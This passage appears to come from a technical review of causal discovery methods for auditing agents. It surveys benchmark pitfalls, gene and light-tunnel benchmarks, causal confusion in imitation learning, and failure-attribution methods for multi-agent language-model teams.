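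Simulations can also reveal the causal order by accident. Suppose A → B → C, and each variable equals its parent plus independent noise with variance 1. The variances of A, B and C are then 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the order. Reisach and colleagues (2021) showed that common simulated benchmarks reveal the causal order in this way. Their baseline, *sortnregress*, sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. If a discovery method can't beat this baseline, its score may come more from the pattern in the variances than from the method.

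Sorting variables by variance doesn't help in real logs, because variance depends on the choice of units. A price in cents has 10,000 times the variance of the same price in dollars. In the refund example, damage, an angry tone and a refund each occur in half of all claims, so all three variables have a variance of 0.25 and can't be sorted by it. Rescaling every variable to the same variance removes this clue from a simulation, so an auditor choosing software should check whether the published tests used rescaled data.

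### Gene networks

*CausalBench* uses real experiments in which biologists reduced the activity of one gene in a cell and measured the activity of others. One dataset has 162,751 cells and interventions on 622 genes, and the other has 162,733 cells and interventions on 383 genes. About 11,000 cells in each had no intervention and provide the observational data. Chevalley and colleagues ran PC, GES and several other methods on the observational data alone, and ran GIES and versions of DCDI on both the observational and interventional data.

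Methods that used interventional data did no better than those that ignored it, although they do better on simulated data. Methods based on causal theory also did no better than other methods. Chevalley and colleagues attribute the weak results to poor scaling and inadequate use of the interventional data. According to *The CausalBench challenge* (2023), the leading methods also stopped improving as interventional data increased, which prompted the organisers to hold a contest for better ones.

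Gene networks are a hard test, partly because nobody knows the true network. The benchmark compares each result with databases of known interactions, but an arrow missing from a database may still be real. The benchmark therefore relies mainly on a second check, which uses held-out cells to see whether the reported arrows correspond to strong effects of interventions. Genes can also influence each other in loops, cells can affect their neighbours, and the cells were at different stages of development when biologists measured them, but most of the tested methods assume none of this happens.

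An auditor has an easier problem because they can set a message's tone or a product's price to an exact value, whereas an intervention could qualify for *CausalBench* by reducing the target gene's activity by 30%. A single decision also contains no loops. The result therefore doesn't show that experiments on agents are uninformative, but it is a good reason not to assume that whole-graph software will use experiments well.

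### Causal chambers

Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, offer an option between simulations and gene data, because their data are real and researchers know the right answer. They built two devices based on well-understood physics, in which a computer program can set and measure many variables. They also provide a causal model of each device, which they checked by experiment.

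*Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) reports results from one of the devices, a light tunnel with 38 variables and 57 arrows. In each of 52 cases, the methods had to find the variable responsible for a fault. At first, the data included that variable. The researchers then removed it, which made it a hidden common cause of the variables it influenced, and required each method to name all of those variables, which numbered between one and seven.

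When the data included the responsible variable, a method called RCG scored 100% and the paper's own method, RCA-DCM, scored 88%. When that variable was hidden, RCG's score fell by 50 points, while RCA-DCM scored 87% and the next best method scored 73%. In cases with several variables to name, RCA-DCM scored 63% and RCG 13%. A method that is perfect on complete data can fail badly when one cause is missing, so an auditor with incomplete logs should look for tests in which the researchers deliberately hid a variable. The task was to trace faults, so the scores don't measure how many of the 57 arrows each method would recover.

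*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) used one of the chambers to test methods that learn the variables themselves from raw data. The paper argues that a method that fails on a device this simple and tightly controlled will probably fail on more complicated systems, but that success on it doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. The second point applies strongly to agents, because training a policy to keep a reading steady can produce cancellations that an untrained device like the light tunnel needn't contain.

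### Causal confusion in imitation learning

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) is an early study of the problem in trained agents. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. In the paper's main example, a program learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded decisions well but drives badly, because the light is an effect of braking.

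De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to what the imitator sees in five standard tasks: MountainCar (driving a car out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games. The previous action usually predicts the next one, although the expert doesn't use it to decide. In Pong, imitators given the previous action predicted the expert's held-out decisions better than imitators without it. But they earned lower rewards when they played, so an auditor who judged the imitators by prediction alone would have chosen the worse players.

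The proposed remedy has two stages:

1. Train one network on all subsets of the inputs. A random mask hides some of the inputs in each training example, and the network also receives the mask. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ masks, so one network learns 2ⁿ imitators.
2. Choose a mask by experiment. The program can run imitators with different masks and record their rewards, or it can find situations in which the imitators disagree most and ask the expert what it would do there.

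The number of masks grows too fast to try them all, so the program fits a linear regression that estimates how much each input helps. It then favours masks that include the helpful inputs.

In MountainCar and Hopper, running the imitators and asking the expert each selected the right inputs. Running the imitators took tens of episodes in Hopper, whereas GAIL, another imitation method, needed about 1,500 to earn similar rewards. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Running the imitators removed the harm from the extra information in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, but asking the expert didn't help in any of the three games.

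They also tested whether the inputs need to be separate variables, by mixing MountainCar's three inputs together with a fixed rotation. The average reward fell from −137 to −145 when the program chose the mask by running imitators, and from −140 to −165 when it chose the mask by querying the expert.

An audit needs to find the inputs the expert uses. Querying the expert can reveal them, but running the imitators finds the inputs an imitator should use to earn reward, which may differ. Suppose the shop rewards refunds for damaged goods and refusals for the rest, and each imitator takes whichever action the refund agent took more often in the logs for the inputs it sees. An imitator that sees only damage takes the rewarded action every time, while one that sees only tone, or both inputs, does so in 90% of cases. The program would therefore select damage, although the agent responds only to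 tone. Asking the agent about a few calm customers with damaged goods would correct the mistake.

### Inputs that matter only in some situations

De Haan and colleagues assume that the same inputs matter throughout a task. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) lets the relevant inputs differ between situations. For example, a driver waiting behind another car at a red light needs to see only the light, but also has to watch the car once the light turns green.

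*ReCCoVER* looks for situations in which a trained policy relies on the wrong input:

1. Find the critical states, where the policy expects more reward than in any state it could reach next.
2. In each one, change a single input to create a situation that the policy has met at most once.
3. Run the policy from there for one to three steps. Do the same with policies trained on other subsets of the inputs.
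4. Flag the state if one of the other policies does much better.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested ReCCoVER on policies with known faults. In the first task, a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The policy also receives a description of the passenger that usually predicts the destination. The researchers randomised the destination input during training, so the policy had to rely on the description. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and flagged four, one for each destination, in which the taxi was about to drop off its passenger.

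In the second task, a car follows another vehicle through a traffic light. The researchers randomised the light during training, and the policy learned to copy the vehicle in front. *ReCCoVER* found two critical states and flagged the one at the light, because the policy ran the red light if the other vehicle did. After the researchers retrained both policies to use the suggested inputs in the problem situations, *ReCCoVER* flagged nothing.

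*ReCCoVER* flagged none of the states in which the taxi picks up a passenger, because the destination makes no difference to the next move there, so these figures don't mean that it missed 12 of the taxi's 16 states. It detects dependences that reduce reward, so it could miss an agent's response to an irrelevant input if the response did no harm within a few steps.

The test was also easier than an audit would be. Gajcin and Dusparic considered only four of the 32 possible subsets of inputs in the taxi task and three of 64 in the traffic task, and the right answer was among them. They also worked out by hand which situations called for different inputs. They describe the work as exploratory.

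### A robot and six distracting cubes

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, applied the 2019 method to a simulated robot that picks up a red cube with one arm and passes it to the other. During training, six other cubes always lay in the same places. The researchers then removed them. The table gives the share of attempts in which the robot completed the transfer, averaged over three trained networks with 50 attempts each:

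| | Extra cubes present | Extra cubes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard imitator | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Imitator trained with masks, best mask | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Imitator trained with masks, random mask | – | 0.48 |
| Imitator trained with masks, nothing hidden | – | 0.02 |
| Standard imitator trained with varied extra cubes | – | 0.34 to 0.91 |

The standard imitator clearly depended on cubes that were irrelevant to the task. Choosing a mask by experiment solved most of the problem, but results with a random mask show that 0.25 of the 0.59 gain came from training with masks, not from finding the right one. Varying the number, colour and position of the extra cubes during training worked even better in the best case, though it required new demonstrations.

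The way the network was trained makes its failure with nothing hidden less surprising. The network represents each image with 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 numbers, and each training mask hid about half of them. The hidden share would almost never differ from 50% by more than half a percentage point, so the network was never trained on anything like a complete image.

Chen and colleagues prove that this approach works even when the inputs depend on each other, so it can be used with ordinary image networks, but the result is then hard to interpret. A mask over 153,600 numbers can make a robot more reliable, but an auditor can't tell from it whether the robot still responds to, say, the colour of the table. The search could also cover only a tiny fraction of the 2^153,600 possible masks, so the chosen one is unlikely to match the true set of parents.

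### Finding the step that made a team of agents fail

Language-model agents often work in teams, with one planning, another searching the web and a third writing the answer. When a team fails, its developers want to know which agent and which step were responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for finding this out, built from 184 failures of 127 systems. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the failures. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team whose runs are much longer.

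Zhang and colleagues define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This definition describes an intervention, but the labels are the judgments of three experts who studied the logs and estimated what would have happened. The experts spent about 84 hours on the task and initially marked 15–30% of their labels as uncertain, then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed. Measured against these labels, the best of three ways of prompting a language model identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, and the best result for the responsible step was 14.2%.

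Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, apply causal discovery to these logs. Their algorithm, CDC-MAS, works roughly as follows:

1. Describe each step by features such as its technical difficulty and the consistency of its text.
2. Summarise the task, the settings and the course of the run in a list of numbers called a context vector, which stands in for hidden common causes.
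3. Build a graph with independence tests that hold the context vector fixed, then orient its edges.
4. Rank the steps by their estimated effect on the failure, and adjust the ranking with simulated corrections.

CDC-MAS identified the responsible step in 36.2% of failures by algorithm-assembled teams and 18.2% of those by the hand-designed team. The best baseline in Ma and colleagues' experiments, a language model that reads the log one step at a time, scored 25.5% and 7.0%. This baseline is a fairer comparison than the 17.1% they cite as the best earlier result.

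The improvement may be less certain than it appears. Ma and colleagues set aside 10% of the benchmark for testing. If the scores come only from that 10%, they are based on about 13 failures of the first kind and six of the second, and the 36.2% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

There are also reasons to doubt that the graph is causal. The algorithm works on fixed logs, and its proof assumes faithfulness and a context vector that captures all the relevant hidden causes. The last step only simulates corrections, so no agent acts differently. Another part of the method, which looks for the responsible agent, reverses the direction of the data flow. If a search agent sends bad data to a writing agent, the reversed arrow runs from the writer to the searcher. This may help trace an error to its source, but the writer can't change what the searcher has already sent.

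A separate experiment gives better evidence that the diagnoses are useful. Ma and colleagues took 50 failed runs, had GPT-4o repair the step their method had identified as the cause of the failure, and ran the team again from that point. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 18.3% after a random change and 15.4% with no change. This shows that the diagnoses often identified something worth fixing. The experiment didn't include repairs based on an ordinary language model's diagnosis, so we can't tell from it whether a causal graph was necessary.

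### Graphs written by a language model

Two newer methods score higher on Who&When without statistical discovery. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, in which a language model divides the run into subtasks and draws arrows between steps that pass information to each other. The model also writes down what each subtask should have achieved. CHIEF then works backwards from the failure and rules out steps that only passed on an earlier error or whose errors the agents later corrected.

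In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) accurately call their method "causal-inspired". A language model draws an arrow from one step to a later one if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It then predicts what the outcome would be if various steps were corrected. This rule for drawing arrows would miss backup inputs. If two agents report the same wrong price to a third, neither report is necessary, so the graph would have no arrow from either.

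CHIEF's developers also report results for FAMAS, an earlier method that runs each failed task repeatedly and analyses how the runs differ. The table shows how often each method found the responsible step:

| Method | Source of the graph | Algorithm-assembled teams | Hand-designed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | No graph | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Reading step by step (GPT-4o) | No graph | 25.5% | 7.0% |
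| CDC-MAS | Independence tests on logs | 36.2% | 18.2% |
| DCFA, average of six models | A language model's judgement | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF | A language model's judgement | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| FAMAS | No graph, but repeated runs | 23.8% | 41.4% |

The figures for DCFA, CHIEF and FAMAS come from tests in which each method was given the correct answer to the team's task. Without it, CHIEF scores 45.6% and 29.3%. With its best model for each kind of team, DCFA reaches 53.2% and 24.1%, so the two methods are about equal on the algorithm-assembled teams. On the hand-designed team, CHIEF gets three more of the 58 failures right.

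Of the methods in the table, only CDC-MAS uses formal discovery, and it does worse than the two that use causal terms without it. The comparison is rough because the underlying language models differ. However, better models can't explain the whole gap, because the plain step-by-step prompt averaged only 27.7% and 13.5% with the six models used to test DCFA.

On the long runs of the hand-designed team, rerunning the task with FAMAS was more informative than any analysis of a single log, although it used about eight times as many tokens as CHIEF. FAMAS only observes how the runs happen to differ. A tool such as *Causal Agent Replay* can test a suspected cause directly by changing a chosen step and letting the agent continue.

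Higher scores on Who&When also may not mean better causal explanations. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers have no agreed definition of attribution. Some studies look for the agent responsible, others for the first visible error or the type of mistake. The survey also describes newer datasets, including TraceElephant, which has 220 failures and emphasises complete records and reproducible environments. If researchers can rerun the failures, they can check whether correcting the blamed step leads to success, instead of relying on an expert's opinion.

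### Standard discovery on a policy with known inputs

None of these agent studies applies GIES, IGSP, DCDI or invariant causal prediction to a trained policy whose true inputs the researchers know, which would be the most direct test of the methods for an auditor. The closest evidence is de Haan and colleagues' MountainCar experiment. The expert was a trained network that used only the car's position and velocity to choose its actions, so the previous action was irrelevant by design.

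De Haan and colleagues first tried to find the expert's inputs from its logs alone. They measured how many bits of information each input carried about the expert's action, both overall and with the previous state and action held fixed:

| Input | Overall | With the previous state and action fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First real input | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second real input | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action | 0.654 | 0.027 |

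Overall, all three inputs appear relevant, and the irrelevant one carries more information than one of the real ones. With the past fixed, all three appear irrelevant. In the last column, the true value for the previous action must be zero because the test already holds that action fixed, so the 0.027 is estimation error. The values for the two real inputs are even smaller. De Haan and colleagues conclude that PC would wrongly rule out all three inputs as causes.

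This happens because the car's previous position, velocity and action completely determine its present position and velocity. Once the test holds those previous values fixed, the agent's real inputs, the present position and velocity, can't vary, so nobody can tell from the logs whether its actions depend on them. The refund logs have the same problem, because tone and damage always agree in them.

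Logs may still be useful for finding a policy's inputs despite this failure. An auditor who has recorded all the present inputs doesn't need to hold the past fixed. They could use the simpler rule for finding parents, holding the car's present position and velocity fixed and checking whether the previous action still helps to predict the next one. For this expert it shouldn't, so the rule might well have given the right answer, but De Haan and colleagues' table doesn't include that test.

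Their experiments on the expert were more successful. They found the right inputs in both MountainCar and Hopper by asking the expert what it would do in selected situations. This method closely resembles score-based discovery with interventions, because the program compares sets of inputs by how well they predict the expert's answers. But MountainCar had only three inputs and Hopper 14, and the study didn't compare this search with randomising each input. The study is therefore better evidence for experimenting on a policy than for any particular discovery algorithm.

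A direct test of discovery methods on a trained agent would require fairly modest resources. Researchers could train a policy that receives only some of the recorded variables, then use the leave-one-out test to confirm which of those inputs affect its actions. These inputs are the true parents. The researchers would give each discovery method the same logs and the same number of additional runs, then measure its precision and recall on the true parents. The comparison should include plain randomisation. If a discovery method could use the logs to find the parents in 200 runs when randomisation needs 2,000, it would be well worth using on an agent whose runs each take a day.
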